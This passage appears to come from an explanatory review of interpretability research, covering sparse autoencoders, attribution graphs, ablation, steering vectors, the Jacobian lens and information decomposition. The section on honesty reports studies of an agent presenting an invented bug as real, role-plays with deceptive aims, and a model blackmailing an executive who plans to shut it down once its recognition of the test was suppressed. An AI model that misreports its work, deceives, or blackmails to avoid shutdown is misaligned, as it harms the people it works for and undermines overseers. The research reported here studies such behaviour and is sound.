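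To test whether larger dictionaries only split old entries, Leask and colleagues added entries from one dictionary to a smaller one. An entry that lowered the error carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raised it duplicated something already represented. They found both kinds, so the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

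The sparsity penalty causes a different problem in larger dictionaries. Suppose a network represents colour and shape independently, with three values each. Six entries would describe this faithfully, with two active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine entries, one for each combination, with one active at a time. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has strength 1, the activations of the separate entries add up to 2. A single "blue square" entry of unit length needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41, to produce the same vector. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower, so training favours combinations that the network may never treat as units.

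Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. The second autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to represent each direction. An "Einstein" direction broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, German things, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E, among others. As a check, they gave a language model descriptions of a direction's components and asked it to pick the original direction from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

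This shows that many entries are not atomic, but the breakdown is rough, since the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. The remaining variation may include what separates Einstein from other famous German scientists, and the model could still use the "Einstein" direction as a single unit. Leask and colleagues also studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries. They are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

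*Understanding AI from the Inside* also lists instability across random seeds among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, so even two dictionaries of the same size may not agree. Gauderis and colleagues propose a general rule for choosing between decompositions. The researcher decides how much error is acceptable and then looks for the shortest description of the model within that limit. They treat the model's layers as one possible decomposition, because the same calculation can often be fitted into fewer layers or spread over more. Their rule would make the choice measurable instead of subjective, but two researchers who accept different amounts of error could still end up with different parts.

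### Attribution graphs

A dictionary describes the activations at one point in the model but does not show how one entry leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents Anthropic's method for tracing these connections, which was applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method begins by training a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Its loss, like the sparse autoencoder's, combines a squared error with a sparsity penalty, but the error is summed over all layers.

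Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a "replacement model". For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. These prompts excluded cases where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model by adding back the reconstruction error at every layer, as "error nodes" that have no interpretation, and by copying the attention patterns from the original model. The corrected model gives exactly the original output by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

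With the attention patterns fixed, every feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. Each contribution is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. These form an attribution graph, with features as nodes and contributions as arrows. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group related features by hand.

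*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives an example of a successful graph. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

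Lindsey and colleagues then tested this account on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made it name something other than a capital. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland changed the answer to "Sacramento". These results are good evidence for the intermediate step, but they do not show that it is the only route to the answer, and the graph also contained a shortcut.

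The method gives a similarly satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they say even those accounts cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. In one graph from the smaller test model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the input tokens, and the rest began at error nodes. When Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malicious code, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show why it refused.

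Feature splitting is a problem here too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features were also less general in larger transcoders. Grouping features by hand hides the problem but again relies on the researcher's judgement.

Copying the attention patterns leaves a different gap, because the graph doesn't show how the model forms them. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but not how the model located the earlier mention. In multiple-choice questions, the graph shows the model copying the letter of the right answer, but not how it chose that answer, because the choice happens inside the attention patterns.

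The replacement may also work by different steps from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over further layers. The graphs are better regarded as hypotheses, and most of the evidence confirming them comes from how interventions change the original model's output.

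Some later research has tried to change the models instead of the tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* covers networks trained from the start to have sparse weights, features or attention, as well as methods that build replacement models for existing networks. Training for sparsity could make circuits easier to find, but it would not show how a network trained without that constraint organises the same computation.

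### What happens when parts are removed

Much of the evidence so far depends on ablation, which has a weakness that Wang and colleagues discovered by accident. To check that they had not missed any name movers, they disabled all three at once. They expected the circuit to fail, but the gap between the names shrank by only 5% because other heads had taken over the copying. They found eight of these backups. Before the ablation, four had behaved like the name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mostly dealt with "John".

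This led them to a stricter test of whether a circuit is complete. If it is, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should have the same effect on both. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so they could test only samples. Removing random sets, or all the heads of one type, gave similar results in both. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the original gap of 3.56.

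The stricter test matters because a circuit can reproduce a behaviour almost perfectly and still omit parts that are able to produce it. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the intact model's gap, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, but it was much easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random and so favours networks that can work without any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it.

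They measured the importance of each whole layer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer directly adds to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since damage to one layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

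In McGrath and colleagues' worked examples, attention layer 20 contributed more after they ablated attention layer 18. Several later MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the predicted token, lowered it less. The other attention layers hardly changed, so the compensation came from a few specific components. The researchers could not tell whether layer 20 restored the missing information or only its effect on the prediction.

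Whole MLPs in GPT-2 small are a more extreme case. Wang and colleagues could remove any one of them except the first, and the model still performed well on the names task. When they removed all the MLPs after the first, the model could not do the task at all. Someone who tested them one at a time might have concluded that eleven of the twelve were unnecessary.

Self-repair is usually partial. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated individual heads in Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens of text. To avoid mistaking noise for repair, it looked at the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. For many heads in the later layers, the parts of the model after them compensated for the ablation, but the output still changed by a small but noticeable amount.

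The effect of removing a component is therefore its own contribution minus whatever the rest of the model makes up for. If a head adds 2 to a logit, and later components add 1.8 more in its absence, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. A result near zero shows that the behaviour does not depend on that component alone, but the intact model may still use it. To show that the model does not use it, researchers also need to measure its direct effect, remove it together with its likely backups, and try inputs on which it might matter more.

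Hinton and colleagues' small network tolerated damage because each unit contributed a little to every word. Self-repair is a different kind of robustness, in which the surviving parts change what they do when another part is missing. A behaviour may depend on only a few heads in the intact model even though many more could produce it.

### Which behaviours have compact circuits?

A circuit can be compact because it has few parts or because it has a short description. The names circuit is compact in both ways, but the one for two-digit addition has many parts and a short description. In Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model, 2,931 features are prominent on such problems. But in Haiku, most of the relevant features fit a simple scheme in which one set of paths estimates the size of the sum and another works out its last digit. For 36 + 59, the second set includes features for numbers ending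 in 6 and 9, which promote answers ending in 5. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers.

Addition was easy to map because researchers could run all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. Ameisen and colleagues had mislabelled several features when they relied on examples from ordinary text. For instance, they thought a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was for sums ending in 5. Researchers can't list every relevant case for a feature connected with refusing requests, so similar errors would be much harder to notice.

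Most behaviours with known compact circuits are narrow and have one right answer, such as a name, a state capital or a sum. Even for these, the network computes the answer along several paths. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms for almost every prompt they examined. When Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport, for example, one path depends on features for Jordan, and another promotes sports in general because the question contains the word "sport". A correct account of one path can therefore leave out much of what produces the answer.

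A compact circuit may exist even where these methods find none. By studying attention heads, researchers had already worked out how small transformers complete "Aunt Sally", and attribution graphs miss that mechanism only because they hold attention fixed. For the scrambled request, the error nodes don't show whether there is a compact circuit. Model size may also matter. Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next model up, and found that some of the heads driving the answer in the names task did not attend to the names, which suggested to them that its circuit is more complicated.

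The known examples are also a biased sample. Wang and colleagues picked their task partly because it has a simple, understandable algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues mainly report the prompts on which their method worked. Their success rate of about a quarter applies to one tool and prompts they selected, so it is a poor guide to how much of a model's behaviour has a compact explanation.

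## What do systems-level methods see in a population of units?

Systems-level methods find directions and shapes in a network's activations that track a property, such as the language of a text or the number of characters in a line. Changing some of these directions changes what the model does. But much of what researchers can read from a population of units plays no part in the task. In one recent study, a small share of a concept's representation produced most of the representation's effect. These methods usually show which variables a network encodes but not how it computes them.

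### Two views of the brain

Neuroscientists faced the same choice between explanations before AI researchers did. On the Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, specific neurons and their connections explain cognition, much as Sherrington explained reflexes. On the Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, a space of possible population activity and movement through that space explain cognition, and the particular neurons and their connections are secondary.

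Monkeys can learn to report with an eye movement which way most of the dots on a screen are moving. A Sherringtonian explanation traces the signal from cell to cell. Neurons in a visual area respond to motion and project to neurons in the parietal cortex, whose activity builds up until the eyes move. A Hopfieldian explanation treats the activity of many prefrontal neurons as one point in a space that has an axis for the motion and an axis for the choice, and it describes the decision as the path of that point.

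A single cell can in principle compute "one or the other but not both", though critics of the Sherringtonian view often argue that it cannot. Suppose a cell receives input A with weight 1 and input B with weight −1, and fires whenever the total is above 0.5 or below −0.5. It responds when exactly one input is active. The better argument against the view is about scale, because a brain built this way would need a dedicated circuit for every such distinction.

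*Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (Lin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) attributes the rise of the Hopfieldian view to denser recordings and to the failure of single-cell activity to explain many cognitive phenomena. Hu and colleagues cite work on the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode task variables after excluding every neuron that was selective on its own.

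The 26-head circuit is a Sherringtonian explanation of how GPT-2 small does the names task. The explanation of how Othello-GPT represents the board is closer to Hopfieldian, since researchers found and edited the board state as a set of directions without first working out which neurons computed it.

### Reading and steering with one direction

The simplest systems-level method needs only two sets of prompts and some arithmetic. Zou and colleagues popularised it in 2023 under the name "representation engineering". A researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ in one property, for example by telling the model to answer honestly in one and dishonestly in the other. The researcher then records the activation vector h at a chosen layer and token for every prompt, and subtracts the average of one set from the average of the other:

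v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

A researcher can instead take the difference dᵢ within each pair and find the unit vector u that maximizes Σ(u · dᵢ)². This vector is the first principal component of the differences, computed without subtracting their mean. Its sign is arbitrary, so the researcher needs the labels to know which direction corresponds to "honest".

The researcher reads the property from a new activation h by projecting h onto the direction, h · v/|v|, and checking whether the result is above or below the midpoint of the two averages. Replacing h with h + αv during processing steers the model, where α sets the strength. A negative α steers the model the other way.

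Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, and three pairs of prompts give these activations:

| Pair | With the property | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 5) | (1, 0) | (2, 5) |
| 2 | (4, 4) | (0, 1) | (4, 3) |
| 3 | (5, 6) | (2, 2) | (3, 4) |
| Average | (4, 5) | (1, 1) | (3, 4) |

The direction v is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) at unit length. The principal component is nearly the same, at (0.59, 0.80). The midpoint of the two averages, (2.5, 3), has a projection of 3.9, which we use as the threshold. A new activation of (2, 2) has a projection of 2.8, so we classify it as lacking the property. Adding half of v moves it to (3.5, 4), which has a projection of 5.3, so we now classify it as having the property.

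Now suppose the next layer takes its input only from unit A. Unit B still separates the two sets perfectly, with values of 4 to 6 in one and 0 to 2 in the other, so a probe on unit B would be right every time even though the next layer doesn't use that unit. Steering along (3, 4) would also work, but only because it raises unit A; the larger component, along unit B, would have no effect. An accurate probe therefore doesn't show that the network uses a direction, and steering can succeed along a direction that only partly matches the one the network uses.

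Both problems occur in practice. Hu and colleagues report that researchers can decode the category of a seen object from large parts of the human visual system, but that only some of these signals predict how people categorise it. Language models also encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require, and a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model uses the property.

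Interventions are stronger evidence, but they can also mislead. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, while permanent damage to it causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits that depend on the region, so its effect overstates what the region itself does. Adding a large vector to a residual stream could have similar side effects. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a component is supposed to do, then predicting which quantities an intervention should change and which it should not.

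### Curves and belief states

A single direction works well for a property that is present or absent, or that varies in strength, but it is less suited to a quantity with many values that the network must tell apart. Suppose a network has to represent counts from 1 to 100 with vectors no longer than 1. If the counts are spaced evenly along a straight line through the origin, neighbouring counts are at most about 0.02 apart. Spacing them evenly around a circle of radius 1 increases the distance to about 0.06, and a curve that winds through more dimensions can separate them further. Such a curve is a simple example of a manifold, a shape that looks flat at close range but may bend through the surrounding space.

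In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a curve of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When text has a fixed line width, the model has to count the characters in the current line to predict where the line will break. Its activations for different counts lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions, with nearby counts close together. Some attention heads rotate this curve relative to a similar one for the line width, which lets the model detect that a line is nearly full. The researchers found the shape first and explained it afterwards. A dictionary of separate features also describes the counts, but it splits the curve into overlapping pieces, which makes it harder to see that they all represent one quantity.

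Shai and colleagues started from a prediction instead. In work published in 2024, they trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov processes, which move at random between hidden states and emit a visible token at each step. An ideal observer of such a process would keep a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state, and update it after every token x:

b′ = bTₓ / (bTₓ𝟏)

Here b is the list of probabilities, and the entry of Tₓ in row i and column j is the chance that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

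For example, suppose a process has two hidden states that each persist with probability 0.9, and it emits the token "x" with probability 0.8 in the first state and 0.2 in the second. An observer who starts at 50–50 gives the first state a probability of 0.74 after one "x" and 0.84 after two. A belief over two states is a point on a line segment, and a belief over three is a point in a triangle, where the beliefs an observer can reach may form a fractal.

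A belief contains everything the past reveals about the future of the process. Shai and colleagues therefore predicted that a transformer trained only to predict the next token would encode the belief, and that a linear map of its activations would reproduce the fractal. They calculated the correct beliefs from the known process, fitted a linear regression from the residual stream to those beliefs, and recovered the fractal. In some processes, different beliefs give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. The networks still represented these beliefs differently, so they encoded more than they needed to predict the next token.

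This is better evidence than finding a shape and explaining it later, because the theory predicted the pattern and the pattern is too intricate to match by chance. However, a regression is a probe, so it can't show by itself that later layers use the belief. The method also requires knowing the hidden process, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

### Directions for words a model could say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) find directions by their causal effect on the model's output. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, assigns each token in the vocabulary the direction that, on average, most raises the model's tendency to produce that token now or later. They applied it mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

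A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final vector changes when one number in an earlier vector changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues compute the average

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

where t is a token position, t′ is the same position or a later one, and E stands for the average over positions and 1,000 texts. If u is the vector that the model uses to score a token at the output, the token's J-lens direction at layer ℓ is J_ℓᵀu. A single text would mix the model's general disposition to say a word with the use of that concept in that particular text. Averaging over many texts is meant to isolate the general disposition.

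To read an activation, Gurnee and colleagues rank all tokens by how strongly the activation points along each token's direction. When Sonnet 4.5 had to compute 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven" appeared near the top of the ranking, although the model wrote neither word. An older method, the tuned lens, fits a linear map that predicts the model's output from an activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the final answer without such intermediate steps. This is because it learns correlations, and an activation that contains an intermediate result also predicts the answer the model will derive from it.

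The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding a few J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25, with positive weights. Unlike an ordinary subspace, it is restricted by the number of vectors that can be combined at once. There are more tokens than dimensions, so all the vectors together may span the whole residual stream. If the three directions of the triangle described earlier were J-lens vectors, a limit of one vector would make the J-space three rays from the origin, while a limit of two would make it the whole plane.

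*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) explains what determines these directions. One can split an averaged Jacobian into separate channels, each of which turns a particular input direction vᵢ into a particular output direction uᵢ and multiplies its length by σᵢ. If w is the token's output vector, its J-lens direction is

j = Σᵢ σᵢ(uᵢ · w)vᵢ

Each J-lens direction is therefore a mixture of channels. If two channels, v₁ and v₂, have strengths 3 and 1, a token that overlaps them by 0.6 and 0.8 has the J-lens direction 1.8v₁ + 0.8v₂. This direction gives more weight to the stronger channel, even though the token overlaps more with the weaker one. The layers above produce the amplification, but the vocabulary determines the choice of one direction per token, so a network could have important channels that no single token picks out.

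*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) also proposes improving the averaging by building the lens from only the strongest pairs of positions. It reports that the large sensitivities are concentrated in effects at or near the same position and at a few specific positions in the text, and it treats the remaining entries as noise.

### Does the model use these directions?

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping two directions. They measured how much of each J-lens vector an activation contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" appears in the J-lens ranking in the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" and "ant" vectors changed the answer to "6". Across 50 prompts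 with an unspoken step like this, the swap produced the intended answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The same direction can also serve several computations. After "France" and "China" were swapped, the model answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens ranking. Swaps of number words worked poorly, either because the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space or because its directions for small numbers don't match those for the number words.

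Some of the successes may have a simpler explanation. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses to the paper that Anthropic invited from outside researchers, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind considers the possibility that the vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. Swapping "France" would then change the answer directly, without any intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which is hard to explain if both swaps act on the same information. But when Nanda and two collaborators repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, swapping the answer always worked better. He suspects that their questions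 were too easy, so the simpler explanation may be right for some facts and some models.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared J-lens directions with difference-of-means directions. They asked the model to talk about a concept, recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. But when they swapped this part to change which item the model said it was thinking of, the new item reached the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

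This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because scaling both parts to the same length made the J-space part nearly four times as strong, relative to the remainder, as it was in the original vector. Verbal reports are also where one would most expect directions chosen for their effect on words to do well.

The tests with an unspoken step are more convincing. In these tests, the J-space part of a concept's direction made up 10 to 15% of the variance and changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, while the remainder changed it in 28%. When the researchers held the J-space values for that concept fixed, the effect of the remainder fell to 6%, so most of its influence had depended on later layers turning it back into a J-space signal. As in the two-unit example, but on a larger scale, a direction found from contrasting prompts steers the model mainly through a small part of itself.

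The same piece of information may matter for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" with "French", and gave it passages with fixed line widths and swapped counts in the forties with counts in the sixties. These are typical results:

| Task | Label in the J-lens ranking? | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Yes | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
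| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Yes | None: the model continues in Spanish |
| Give the number of characters in a line | Yes | "46" becomes "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | "F" becomes "S" |
| Break lines at the right width | No | None |

When the model continues a Spanish passage, a probe for the word "Spanish" would succeed, but it wouldn't show how the model stays in Spanish. The model must also encode the language in some other form, because it keeps writing correctly after the swap. It must likewise track line length outside the J-space, perhaps with a curve like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Results from one task therefore can't establish whether a direction matters in general.

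### Directions for honesty and other traits

In 2025, Anthropic researchers and colleagues used contrasting prompts to derive "persona vectors" for character traits such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) in two open models. Each vector was the difference between the model's mean activations for responses that showed the trait and for responses that did not. Steering along a vector brought out the trait, and shifts along it during further training correlated with changes in the model's later behaviour.

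Gurnee and colleagues ran a more detailed causal test of honesty on Claude Haiku 4.5. They stopped ten thousand tasks at random points and added a question to each, asking the model to reflect. They trained the model only on reflections that applied ethical principles to the situation, not on the actions in the tasks. During testing, they did not ask it to reflect.

One test used 27 records of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had created one itself. The model had to summarise its progress, and another language model scored the summary from 0 for openly admitting this to 1 for presenting the invented bug as real. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. It also brought words such as "ethical" and "honestly" into the J-lens ranking before the model wrote anything. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22, so most of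 the improvement depended on them. The untrained model's score stayed at 0.25 after the same removal, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the rise.

The second test, which used 100 role-plays whose instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, gave a weaker result. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the directions of 63 words raised it only to 0.23. Removing them also raised the untrained model's score, to 0.48, so those directions affected honesty even without the training.

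Interventions on words are harder to interpret when the model writes out its reasoning. In a scenario that gives the model a chance to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed directions for words like "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it said the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. They conclude that recognising the test was one cause of its good behaviour. Nanda points out that removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write the words, and that whether it has written them could affect what it does next. The change in behaviour could therefore be due to the written text as much as to unspoken recognition of the test.

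### Is the J-space a workspace?

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in the brain. According to the theory, many specialised processes work in parallel, and information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a shared, limited-capacity store that broadcasts it to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues looked for structural signs of such a store in the J-space. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

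They expected it to operate only in part of the network, and found coherent content in the layers from just over a third of the way through the network to shortly before the output. Early layers gave mostly noise, and the last layers represented the next token. A different measurement, of information available only from several sources together, also distinguishes the middle layers.

The J-space also has limited capacity. About 25 J-lens vectors were active at a time, and they explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would. These vectors don't each represent a separate idea, and the number of words present depended on how closely related the words were. After the model read a few animals from a list, its J-space contained nearly all of a family of 80 animal words, including many it had not yet read. When the words were unrelated, it contained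 only about six of the words the model had read, with only one or two in any single layer.

To look for broadcasting, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the next MLP responds to a direction. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors produced up to about ten times the response to random directions. They also found the 1% of attention heads in these layers that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. Disabling those heads changed the model's top prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. However, the model then reported concepts that the researchers had inserted into its activations 9% of the time, down from 54%.

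The theory also predicts ignition, meaning that when evidence is ambiguous, information should enter the workspace all at once or not at all. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, objected that an early draft did not show this, and proposed varying the strength of an input gradually. The paper now includes such a test, in which the researchers blended the input vectors of two countries in different proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about the depth where the J-space becomes active, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other. The main measurement used whole activations rather than the J-lens, so the lens can't have produced the switch.

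These results support the theory's description of what a workspace does better than its description of how the brain implements one. Dehaene and Naccache note that the brain sustains conscious content through recurrent loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass through its layers. They also note that the J-space shares its units with everything else the model represents. Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI, consider the case for a global workspace inconclusive. Nanda leaves the comparison with a workspace aside but is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, which the J-space approximates.

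His replication supports a narrower claim than the paper's. On Qwen 3.6 27B, the swaps had a weak but positive effect on verbal reports, and the division into layers was less clean. The experiments on planning rhymes and arithmetic failed, though he says his team's errors or the weaker model could be responsible. Some evidence also suggests that the structure extends beyond one company's models and even beyond text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds that the J-spaces of language and vision models match approximately after a rotation.

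Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens covers only concepts with a single-token name. A phrase like "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a ranking that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. The early layers appear empty, which could be a fact about the model or a failure of the lens. No one can yet predict which tasks will depend on the J-space. The researchers describe tasks that don't depend on it as automatic, but they define "automatic" partly by that independence.

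Researchers also don't know how information enters the J-space. For the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens for Opus 4.5 ranks 21 highest at first, then 42, and finally 49 in the last layers. That order is good evidence that the model calculates in steps, and activation patching confirmed the depths at which each step matters. But the method doesn't identify the heads and neurons that turn 21 into 42.

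## Can a network be shown to be more than the sum of its parts?

Researchers can show that parts of a network together predict something that none of them predicts alone. This gives a precise meaning to the claim that a whole is more than the sum of its parts, even if the parts jointly determine everything the whole does. But the result depends on what they count as a part and on several other choices that the mathematics leaves open. The main study of this kind on language models found joint prediction mostly among attention heads in the middle layers. Damaging those heads harmed the models more than damaging others, but the study did not test whether the heads mattered because of their joint behaviour or because of their position.

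### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Mutual information, I(X; Y), is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. It gives the total information that two sources provide about a target, but not how that information is divided between them. Two attention heads that carry the same information can have the same total as two that are informative only as a pair.

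Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, splits the total into four amounts. Redundant information (Red) is available from each source by itself. Unique information (Un₁ or Un₂) is available from only one of them. Synergistic information (Syn) is available only from both together. For sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, the amounts satisfy three equations:

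I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂

Researchers can estimate the left-hand sides from data, but three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so they need a separate definition of one of the amounts. A common choice is minimum mutual information (MMI), which Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, write as

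Red = min{I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y)}

Redundancy is then the information the less informative source provides, and synergy is the joint information minus what the more informative source provides. The table applies this definition to fair bits, which are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The two sources are independent except in the second row.

| Target | Each source alone | Both sources | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
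|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or: 1 if the sources differ, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A bit that both sources copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND: 1 if both sources are 1, otherwise 0 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The pair of sources itself | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With exclusive-or, learning one source leaves the target as uncertain as before, while learning both determines it, so the whole bit is synergistic. With two copies, either source determines the target and the other adds nothing, so the whole bit is redundant. Both results follow from the three equations as long as none of the amounts is negative, so they don't depend on MMI.

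The last row does depend on MMI. Each source supplies its own bit of the pair, so the natural answer is one unique bit each. MMI instead counts one bit as redundant because the sources provide equal amounts of information, even though the information is different. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that MMI can find redundancy between uncorrelated sources. Subtracting the second and third equations from the first shows that the data determine Syn − Red, so any definition that overstates redundancy also overstates synergy by the same amount.

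The amount of synergy depends on how it is defined. For the AND gate, Riedl and Rosas work through an alternative measure that gives 0.31 bits instead of 0.5. They say that some of the properties researchers want from a definition are incompatible, and that no definition is best for every purpose. Recent studies of reasoning in language models use different definitions. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses MMI, while *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) starts from a definition of unique information.

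Synergy also arises in cases other than exclusive-or. Suppose two sources each report a fair bit correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. One report provides 0.53 bits of information about the original bit, and both together provide 0.74, because two reports that agree are more trustworthy than one. Under the minimum mutual information (MMI) measure, 0.21 bits are synergistic, although the sources are noisy copies of the same bit. Positive synergy is therefore weak evidence that a network combines different pieces of information into something new.

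### A test for emergence over time

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) uses this decomposition to define emergence in systems that change over time. One of its examples is a string of bits whose parity (whether the number of ones is even or odd) tends to persist. At each step, the system picks a new string at random. With probability γ it picks from the strings with the same parity as the current one, and otherwise from the rest. No single bit of the current string helps to predict the next string's parity or any of its bits, but the current parity helps to predict the next parity. If γ is 0.9, the current parity provides 0.53 bits of information about the next parity.

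Rosas and colleagues consider a system with n parts and a macro variable V, such as the parity, that depends only on the current state of the parts, so anyone who knows the complete state learns nothing more about the future from V. They call V causally emergent if it provides information about the system's future that no part provides by itself. A stricter version requires information that no group of up to k parts provides. They prove that a system has such a variable if and only if its parts have synergistic information about its future, so researchers can in principle detect emergence without knowing which variable is emergent.

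When applied to data, "causal" here means only that one thing predicts another. Rosas and colleagues also use "downward causation" for cases in which the whole predicts a single part. For example, the parity of the current string of bits can determine the first bit of the next string. The parity is a function of the bits, so no force acts on them from above.

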